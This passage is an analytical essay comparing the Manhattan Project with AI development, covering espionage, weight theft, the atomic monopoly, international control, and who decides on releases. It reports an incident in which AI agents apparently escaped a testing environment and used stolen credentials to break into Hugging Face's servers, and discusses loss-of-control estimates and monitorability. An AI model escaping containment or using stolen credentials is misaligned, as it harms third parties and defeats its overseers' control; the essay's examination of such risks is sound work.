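The Soviet Union had good sources from the start. John Cairncross, a British civil servant, sent Moscow a summary of the MAUD report in September 1941, at about the time American scientists learned what was in it. Three men at Los Alamos mattered most for the bomb's design:

- Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee and communist who came with the British team, passed on a very detailed description of the plutonium bomb.
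- Theodore Hall, an American physicist who was 19 when he approached the Soviets, independently gave them another.
- David Greenglass, a machinist, described the shaped explosives that crush the plutonium.

Spies gave the Soviet Union 10,000 typed pages in total, by one Soviet estimate. Having two accounts of the bomb's design was valuable because Soviet officials worried that a single account might be an American trick. The first Soviet bomb was a copy of the American plutonium bomb.

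The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years and six weeks after Trinity. Ord gives the usual estimate that spying saved one to two years, so perfect secrecy might have extended the American lead to five or six. Historians disagree about the estimate. David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), thought the Soviets could have built a bomb without spies by 1951 or 1952. Michael Gordin, in *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009), doubts that spying saved them much time, because they laboriously checked every stolen result. Uranium was also a bottleneck. The head of the Soviet programme said that ore and metal seized in Germany brought his first plutonium reactor forward by about a year, as much time as the lower estimate for spying.

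Ord argues that AI safety research has to proceed alongside the rest of AI development. Some people have suggested building powerful AI first and working out how to control it just before it reaches general intelligence, using whatever lead the developer has by then. Ord replies that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, key ideas would leak within about two months to two years, so rivals would be close behind and there would be no time left for safety.

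The conclusion is sensible, but the Soviet case supports it less well than it seems to. The Soviet Union had the ideas early but still needed four years, because it had to find uranium, build reactors and extract plutonium. Britain, whose scientists had worked at Los Alamos, did not test a bomb until 1952. Ord's argument works only if an AI rival could turn what it steals into a working system much faster than the Soviet Union could.

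### Copying a model

Theft could probably end a lead in AI faster than it helped end the American nuclear monopoly. Soviet engineers learned what to build from Fuchs's papers, but they still had to build it, whereas a stolen set of model weights is the finished product. Anyone who copies the file and has enough suitable computers can run the model the same day. This is the strongest part of Aschenbrenner's case for state-level security, but it draws little support from the Manhattan Project, because no spy there could have copied a working bomb.

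When 80,000 Hours asked Toner whether the United States was on track to stop China from stealing its best models at the last minute, she answered "No." She thought the best hope was that China would not bother, because freely available models were nearly as good. She also thought stopping a sophisticated state was extremely hard, but better security was still worth having against weaker thieves such as terrorist groups.

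Stealing a model gives a country a limited advantage, because the model does not improve after the theft and building a better one takes a great many chips. A country short of chips can also run fewer copies. A country with more computing power would therefore keep that advantage even if theft erased its lead in models. But a lead in models also shrinks without theft. Toner points out that the computing power needed to match a given system falls quickly once someone has built it, so a model like GPT-3, which was at the limit of what was possible in 2020, is now easy to recreate.

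Two cases from early 2026 show other ways know-how can leak. In January a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage for taking thousands of pages about the company's AI chips and data centres to benefit China. His case is the closest recent parallel to that of Fuchs, because he took engineering knowledge. In February Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to put questions to Claude and train their own models on the answers. The Manhattan Project had no equivalent to this kind of leak because it had no customers.

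Vetting staff is the traditional remedy, and it has a poor record. British security officers knew of reports that Fuchs was a communist but cleared him because the programme needed physicists. Groves overrode his security staff to clear Oppenheimer, who had many communist friends, and without him the bomb might well have come later. Excessive suspicion has also done harm. In 1955 the United States deported Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist, after years of unproven allegations, and he went on to lead China's missile programme. American AI depends even more on immigrants. Toner calls the country's ability to attract them a "huge asymmetric advantage", which it would lose if it vetted staff by nationality.

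The better policy is to guard the weights closely and be much more relaxed about ideas. A company can keep the weights, which are a few files, on isolated machines that few people can reach. Ideas are harder to contain because thousands of employees know them and take them along when they change jobs. Keeping ideas secret would also hide safety problems from the outsiders most likely to notice them. Much of Groves's secrecy was meant to keep Congress from asking what the project cost.

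### The atomic monopoly

The case for secrecy assumes that a lead is very valuable. Writers on AI call a lead a "decisive strategic advantage" if it would let its holder overpower or dictate to all rivals. The American atomic monopoly, from July 1945 to August 1949, is the closest thing to a historical test of this idea.

American officials disagreed about how long the monopoly would last. Groves thought the Soviets might need 20 years, partly because he believed they had almost no good uranium. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran American wartime science, had told the secretary of war in September 1944 that any country with good scientists and industry could catch up in three or four years. Their estimate was about right, but the government did not plan around it. In July 1949 the CIA predicted that the Soviets would most probably have a bomb in mid-1953. Its analysts repeated the forecast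 on 20 September, three weeks after the Soviet test. The Americans had overestimated Germany and now underestimated the Soviet Union, so the advice to check whether a rival is racing applies just as much to people who feel safely ahead.

The monopoly also gave the United States less military power than it seemed to. The country had nine bombs in mid-1946, 13 a year later and about 50 in mid-1948. None was kept assembled, and a team of 39 men needed two days to put one together. Only about 30 bombers could carry them. The arsenal could have destroyed several cities, but it probably could not have stopped the Red Army from overrunning Western Europe.

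The four-year American monopoly on atomic bombs gave the United States little control over Soviet behavior, though it may have made Stalin more careful. In June 1948 he blockaded the western sectors of Berlin. Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain, the type that had bombed Hiroshima, but these had not been modified to carry atomic weapons. The Western powers supplied the city by air for almost a year until Stalin gave up. The monopoly also did not prevent the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia in February 1948 or win any Soviet concession on Eastern Europe. However, Stalin did not shoot down the supply planes, and he refused to back a North Korean invasion of the South in 1949 but agreed in 1950, after the first Soviet atomic test. The communists had also won in China by then, and American troops had left Korea, so the bomb was at most one reason he changed his mind.

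### Whether an AI lead would be more decisive

The main reason to expect more from AI is economic. In *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)* (Wiblin and Harris, 2024), Shulman, a researcher whose work has influenced many people at AI companies, notes that the human brain runs on 20 watts. He argues that if computers could do the work of a skilled professional for a similar amount of power, an hour of expert labour would cost less than a cent in electricity. AI systems would then design and run robots, which would build more chips, power plants and robots. Growth would no longer depend on the number of people, and the economy might double in months.

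Sunlight limits how many artificial brains we could power, but that limit is distant. Capturing 5% or 10% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth would supply about a million watts per person. At 20 watts each, that would run 50,000 artificial brains for every person alive.

Such growth would make short leads matter. If an economy doubles every three months, a one-year lead makes it 16 times as large as a rival that was the same size and has not started. If it doubles once a year, the same lead makes it twice as large. At an ordinary 4% a year, even a four-year lead, as long as the atomic monopoly, would make it only 17% larger. The bomb did not speed up the American economy, so the monopoly never compounded in this way.

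Shulman argues that countries could turn down nuclear power because cheaper electricity would not decide the Cold War, but every great power either built nuclear weapons or relied on an ally's. He thinks AI has "some of the geostrategic demand of nuclear weapons" and far more economic value than nuclear power, so governments would find it very hard to hold back from developing it. But he thinks the great powers might agree to go more slowly if each could be sure the others would too.

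Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, reaches a similar view from older history. He told 80,000 Hours that new technology only creates an option, and "military–economic competition" forces people to take it. His example is Japan, which largely gave up firearms and kept foreigners out for about two centuries, until Americans arrived in steamships in 1853 and threatened to bombard the coast. Within 15 years the old regime had fallen and Japan was industrializing as fast as it could. This is good evidence that a country cannot ignore a powerful technology forever. It is weaker evidence for decisive leads, because the gap that let the Americans dictate to Japan had taken generations to develop, and Japan was a great power itself within decades.

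Shulman's argument assumes that the rival stays out of the boom while the leader grows, but a rival with stolen weights and its own factories could start doubling soon after the leader does. It also assumes that a much larger economy would give the leader control over other states, but a country 16 times richer than its rival would still lose its cities if the rival retaliated with nuclear weapons. In *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, an interview from March 2026, two security scholars associated with the Carnegie Endowment argue that even a massive lead in AGI would not let a state impose its will on a rival that could still answer an attack with a devastating nuclear strike.

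AI might take away a country's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack by finding every missile launcher and submarine, disabling the systems that pass on orders to fire, or making missile defence work. Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt it. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed them, says they think AI could help with targeting but would run up against physics and countermeasures. Seawater blocks radio and light, for example, so an algorithm may have no signal to work on. The attacker would also need to succeed against almost everything at once, with no chance to rehearse, since one surviving submarine can destroy many cities. Their conclusion is probably right, but a superintelligence might design sensors and weapons that nobody has thought of. Even then, a government would have to be extraordinarily confident in such technology before it attacked.

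In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state would sabotage a rival it saw nearing an AI monopoly, first by hacking the rival's training runs and, if that failed, by attacking its data centres. They call the resulting stand-off "mutual assured AI malfunction" and think it already rules out an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence, because China would almost certainly notice such a project and act to stop it.

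The Norwegian heavy water plant, which commandos sabotaged in February 1943 and American bombers hit that November, is a precedent for attacking a rival's project. But the Allies were already at war with Germany, so the attacks could not start one. Bombing a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons could start the war that the attacker was trying to avoid. The attacker would also have to judge from outside how close the other side was, which the CIA failed to do with the Soviet bomb in 1949. Hacking is more plausible because it is easier to deny. Even so, the Soviet Union did not sabotage Oak Ridge or Hanford to prevent an American monopoly, but used its agents inside the project to copy the bomb. A state that can steal a model's weights has the same reason not to sabotage the data centre.

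## Who decided how the bomb was used and controlled

### The calculation about the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942 Oppenheimer led a small study group on bomb designs. One member, the physicist Edward Teller, realized that an atomic explosion would be hotter than anything ever seen on Earth. He worried that the heat might set off fusion, the joining of light nuclei, in the nitrogen of the air or the hydrogen of the oceans, and that the reaction would spread around the world. Oppenheimer told Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory. Compton later recalled thinking it "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run such a risk.

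The physicists could work out on paper whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. A fire spreads only if it produces heat faster than it loses it, so they compared the energy that fusing nitrogen would release with the energy that the heated air would radiate away, and found that the losses were larger. Teller and two colleagues wrote up a fuller version in August 1946, a year after Trinity. They calculated that the reaction would die out even if nitrogen fused very readily.

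Ord objects to how the scientists checked whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Secrecy ruled out outside review, and the people doing the calculations wanted the bomb to go ahead. He suggests that a separate team should have repeated the work and that a "red team" should have argued for stopping. He also cites the Castle Bravo test of 1954, which was three times as powerful as Los Alamos had predicted because its scientists wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not react. The comparison is a little unfair, since predicting a bomb's power means getting every important reaction right, whereas the 1942 group only had to show that the air would lose more energy than it could possibly produce.

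AI developers can't do such a calculation, because nobody knows a law that determines when people would lose control of an AI system. Physicists in 1942 did know the laws that govern how hot gas gains and loses energy. The physicist Max Tegmark has urged AI companies to calculate what he calls the "Compton constant", the probability of losing control of a very powerful AI. In 2025 he and three students measured how well weaker AI models could supervise stronger ones in a few games, and from the results they estimated a chance above 90% that a race to AGI would end in loss of control. But they had to guess how results from games would carry over to superintelligence, and a different guess could give a low number from the same data.

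Developers can still follow Ord's advice about review. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The company asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. The incident received more outside scrutiny than the ignition calculation did before Trinity.

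### Bohr's appeal and the Baruch Plan

From 1941 Roosevelt restricted nuclear policy decisions to a few senior officials, and Vannevar Bush told the scientists not to discuss or suggest policy. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr was famous enough to bypass Bush. He wanted the United States and Britain to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it and to open talks on international control, because he expected an arms race otherwise. He met Churchill in May 1944 and failed to persuade him. Roosevelt seemed receptive in August, but in September the two leaders agreed to keep the bomb secret and to make sure that Bohr leaked nothing to the Russians.

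Ord thinks the plan would have given away little, since Soviet spies already had the secrets. Its benefit is less clear, because Stalin knew about the project and the news would have been useful to him mainly as a sign of good faith. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, also note that Bohr's memorandum left out how anyone would verify an agreement or what would happen to existing plants.

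Less than two years later, international control was official American policy. In March 1946 consultants including Oppenheimer wrote the Acheson–Lilienthal Report. They thought inspections alone would fail, because an inspector would have to tell a peaceful plant from a military one. They proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations that would own the world's uranium, run every dangerous plant and supply fuel for national power stations. It would spread its plants among several countries so that no country would hold all of them if the system collapsed.

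Bernard Baruch, the financier whom Truman chose to present the plan, made its terms tougher. He demanded swift punishment for violators and an end to the UN Security Council veto on atomic matters. He also wanted the plan to start with a survey of Soviet uranium resources, before the United States gave up anything. On 14 June 1946 he told the UN that its members had to choose "between the quick and the dead", as Williams (2005) recounts. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that all countries destroy their atomic bombs within three months of a treaty, at a time when only the United States had any. Ten countries voted for the American plan in December, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, so the plan failed.

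Zaidi and Dafoe think that any one of several causes would have been enough to defeat the plan. The two governments distrusted each other, and by the middle of 1946 both were negotiating mostly for propaganda. But they argue that a very disruptive technology can briefly win respect for proposals that would normally look naive. They found that much of the support was cynical, that secrecy probably did harm and that scientists needed more political skill. They warn against reading too much into the outcome of a single case, since one different event might have changed it.

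The most useful lesson for AI is about the order of steps in an agreement. Hatz reports an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that rivals will not accept an agreement that locks in one country's lead. Baruch asked the Soviet Union to reveal its secrets while the United States kept its bombs, and an American proposal to inspect Chinese data centres first would have the same fault. Signore Galilei's blog post *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) argues instead that limited measures aimed at particular dangers may work better than a single world monopoly. Later history supports this, since the IAEA, founded in 1957 with far weaker powers than Baruch proposed, still exists, whereas nobody ever set up his authority.

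### AI has had no Hiroshima

When Baruch spoke at the UN, everyone there knew what the bomb had done to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Zaidi and Dafoe list this as one difference from AI, which may not cause any such harm before governments have to decide how to control it. They add that AI accidents are harder to picture and can sound far-fetched. These differences weaken the hope that governments will once again take radical plans for international control seriously.

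The Hugging Face break-in came closest to filling the gap. About a week after OpenAI disclosed it, AI company employees released *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,171 people on the need for ways to slow AI development. According to Huxiu's Chinese-language report *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, objected that preaching AI doom and centralizing control was more dangerous, though Meta's chief scientist had signed.

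Three months later people still disagreed about what had happened, whereas nobody in October 1945 could have disputed that the bomb had destroyed Hiroshima. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, argued that OpenAI had failed to restrict its agents properly and that they had simply followed a logical route to an outside server. That route involved stolen credentials, so this explanation does not seem reassuring.

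AI may never have a single event like that. *Today's AI Threat*, published by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, compares AI's dangers to nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities cools the climate and harvests fail, rather than to a blast. If damage builds up through disinformation and political division, there is no obvious time to call a conference. But even Hiroshima did not produce agreement on what to do, since it persuaded many Americans to support international control while Stalin responded by speeding up his own bomb project.

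### The decision to bomb Japan

Truman learned the details of the Manhattan Project only after he became president in April 1945. In May his secretary of war, Henry Stimson, set up the Interim Committee to advise on the bomb. Its eight members included Bush, Conant and James Byrnes, who soon became secretary of state. On 1 June they recommended using the bomb on Japan as soon as possible, without warning, against a war plant surrounded by workers' homes. One member, Ralph Bard of the Navy Department, later changed his mind and asked that Japan be given a few days' warning.

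Four physicists, Oppenheimer, Fermi, Lawrence and Compton, formed the committee's scientific panel. The committee asked them whether a harmless demonstration could persuade Japan to surrender. They reported on 16 June that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. A demonstration bomb might fail, and the Japanese government might not believe what it saw.

Scientists in Chicago had already argued for a demonstration. The physicist James Franck had joined the laboratory there on condition that he could put his views to someone senior before the bomb was used. On 11 June he and six colleagues, including Szilard, finished the Franck Report. They proposed exploding a bomb in a desert or on a barren island in front of observers from many countries. They argued that a surprise attack would destroy the trust needed for international control and start an arms race. Franck took the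 report to Washington, where officials told him Stimson was away, and he left it at Stimson's office.

Szilard then petitioned the president. In a petition dated 17 July, he and 69 others asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had been told the surrender terms in detail and had refused them, and to consider the danger of an arms race. Szilard sent it through official channels. Groves held it until 1 August, then passed it to Stimson's office. Truman, who was still at the Potsdam Conference in Germany that day, never saw it. When Szilard wanted to publish the petition after the war, the Army told him it was secret. Ord writes that Groves took action against Szilard and fired many of the signers.

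The signers were a minority even in Chicago, but so were the supporters of immediate full use. In a July poll of 150 scientists at the laboratory, 15% wanted to use the bomb in the most effective military way. The most popular choice, with 46%, was a "military demonstration" in Japan followed by another chance to surrender. Some who chose it may have meant an attack on a city, so the poll does not show that most of the scientists agreed with Franck.

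The four scientists on the panel considered the same question as Franck and reached the opposite answer, so the lesson is not that scientists should have made the decision. The process was bad because officials asked a narrow question about ending the war, and the people with the most to say about the following decades had no reliable way to be heard. Byrnes also gave Szilard a poor reason for bombing a city when he told him in May that Congress would want to know what it had got for $2 billion.

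### Who decides to release an AI model

On 10 August 1945, the day after Nagasaki, Truman ordered that no more atomic bombs be dropped without his express permission. American presidents have kept that power since. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, compares the president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons with the power of AI company chiefs such as Sam Altman and Dario Amodei to release models that could eventually help harm millions of people. She finds the comparison useful as a warning about leaving such decisions to one person. Most Americans are uncomfortable with the president's authority, according to a poll she cites, and some members of Congress want to limit it.

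The comparison is inexact, and in one way sole authority is harder to defend in AI. The usual defence is speed, because a president may have only minutes to respond to incoming missiles. A company can delay a release for a month, so it has time to consult other people. But company chiefs do answer to boards, investors and courts. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, though he was back within five days after most of the staff threatened to leave.

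Outsiders can usually question an AI company's decisions only after the company has acted. In September 2026, when OpenAI's Astra model was already in use, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked why the company had released it weeks after the Hugging Face episode, despite having acknowledged that Astra would be harder to monitor.

Gibbons also quotes two experts who point out that nuclear weapons have no counterpart to the public release of a model. This undermines any plan to control AI by restricting who can order its use, as the United States does by leaving that decision on nuclear weapons to the president. Once a company releases a model, millions of users decide what to do with it, and most of them do something harmless or useful. The company can cut off customers who use the model through its servers, but it cannot recall weights that people have downloaded. Rules on testing before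 release, like those for medicines, therefore fit AI better than rules on who can order its use. They would still miss some dangers that arise before release, such as when agents in an internal test broke into Hugging Face.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

If a few executives make the decisions, the public depends heavily on employees who can say that something is wrong. On 1 October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who worked on safety. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) reported the company's explanation that an investigation had confirmed breaches of its procedures.

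Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied a week later in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a public letter to the company's oversight bodies. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports Korbak's account that OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that he was losing his job over how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said. Wang said OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. The three write in the letter that she had the access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, and that when she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

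Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable, meaning people can still follow a model's reasoning well enough to catch it misbehaving. According to the letter, he removed sensitive details before sharing documents and believed senior managers supported the work. All three denied leaking information about Astra to the press. Balesni thinks OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

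OpenAI rejects this. The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving several violations, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes a 9 October statement in which the company wrote that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI has not disclosed the specific reasons.

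The public evidence does not settle who is right. The three admit to most of the contacts and to the opened email, but dispute that any of it broke the rules at the time. A company with valuable secrets needs rules about sharing them, and it may have good reasons not to discuss former staff in public. But remaining staff have to guess what is allowed, which will probably make them say less to outside auditors. The three asked OpenAI to write down how staff may work with outside safety groups, which would help whichever account is true.

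They could at least publish their complaint within days, whereas Szilard could not publish his petition even after the war. A private company has less power to silence people than a wartime army, which is an argument against moving AI research into a secret government project.

### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet atomic test of August 1949 forced a decision on whether to build a much more powerful weapon, the hydrogen bomb. It would use an atomic explosion to ignite fusion, and its power had no known upper limit. Teller and Lawrence wanted a crash programme. The Atomic Energy Commission asked for advice from its General Advisory Committee, a group of scientists and engineers chaired by Oppenheimer.

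All eight members at the October meeting advised against an all-out effort. They had technical doubts, since no workable design existed, but their case was mostly moral and strategic. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and Conant, thought the United States should never build the weapon. Fermi and the physicist Isidor Rabi called it "necessarily an evil thing", but their opposition was conditional, and they wanted the United States to invite other countries to join it in pledging not to develop the weapon. They argued that the pledge would need no inspectors, because a test would reveal a violation and the United States had enough atomic bombs to retaliate.

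The Commission's members split three to two against the hydrogen bomb. Truman then turned to a committee of three: Dean Acheson, who was by then secretary of state; the defence secretary; and David Lilienthal, the Commission's chairman. At a meeting on 31 January 1950 that lasted about seven minutes, Truman asked whether the Russians could build a hydrogen bomb. His advisers said yes, and he told them to go ahead. Lilienthal was the only one of the three with serious objections. Almost no one else had a say, and most people knew of the debate only because a senator had blurted out the secret on television the previous November.

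The United States tested its first true hydrogen bomb in November 1952. In August 1953, the Soviet Union tested a bomb that used fusion but got most of its power from fission. It tested a true hydrogen bomb in November 1955.

Stalin would probably not have matched American restraint. Soviet physicists had begun work on the hydrogen bomb by 1948, well before Truman's decision. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design it and later became a dissident, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have seen American restraint as either a trick or stupidity. Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that the United States could still have safely waited for a Soviet test and then caught up quickly, because its large atomic arsenal would have protected it in the meantime. In 1952 it tested a fission bomb more than 30 times as powerful as the one dropped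 on Hiroshima. York's argument is convincing about the military risk, but Truman would probably have struggled to explain to voters why the Soviets had built the hydrogen bomb first.

People debating a pause before the next level of AI capability face the same two uncertainties: whether rivals would pause too, and what they would lose if rivals did not. *Pacing the Frontier* accepts that no company or country wants to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development everywhere, in case automated AI research gets out of control. This resembles Fermi and Rabi's conditional pledge more than Oppenheimer's outright refusal. Huxiu reports that some critics suspect leading companies want to change the rules because they have started to fall behind.

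An AI pause would be harder to arrange than a hydrogen bomb pledge. A hydrogen bomb explosion scatters radioactive debris that aircraft can collect thousands of miles away, but a training run leaves no such evidence. Pausing alone might also put a country at a greater disadvantage. Zaidi and Dafoe observe that nuclear weapons add little once a country can survive an attack and retaliate, whereas there is no obvious point at which more AI stops being useful. If AI speeds up AI research, a country that waited might not be able to catch up as York thought the United States could. The case for preparing a joint pause is therefore much stronger than the case for a unilateral one.

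### The Oppenheimer hearing

In December 1953 the Atomic Energy Commission suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance, partly because he had opposed the hydrogen bomb. Lewis Strauss, who now led the commission, strongly supported the bomb. The other charges covered Oppenheimer's communist friends and relatives in the 1930s and 1940s. Groves had known about most of these associations when he cleared him in 1943.

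A three-man board heard the case in April and May 1954. The FBI had tapped Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers and passed what it learned to Strauss. His lawyers had no clearance, so they could not see documents the other side used to question him. Teller testified that he would rather see the country's vital interests in hands he understood better. The board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, and the Commission agreed four to one in June, a day before the clearance was due to expire.

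The government's one serious complaint was that in 1943 Oppenheimer had lied to security officers about a friend's approach to him on behalf of the Soviets, which he admitted at the hearing. But officials had known about the lie for years and had kept employing him. Oppenheimer died in 1967. In December 2022 the energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, annulled the decision because the Commission had broken its own rules.

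Scientists who might join a government AGI project have reason to study the case. If an adviser who gives unwelcome advice has ever broken a security rule, officials can choose when to act on it. A scientist who lost a clearance in 1954 also lost access to the facts needed to argue about weapons policy, and no other American employer could restore that access. A researcher whom OpenAI dismisses can still work for Anthropic or Google, but would have no other lab to go to after being dismissed from the merged project that Aschenbrenner forecast.
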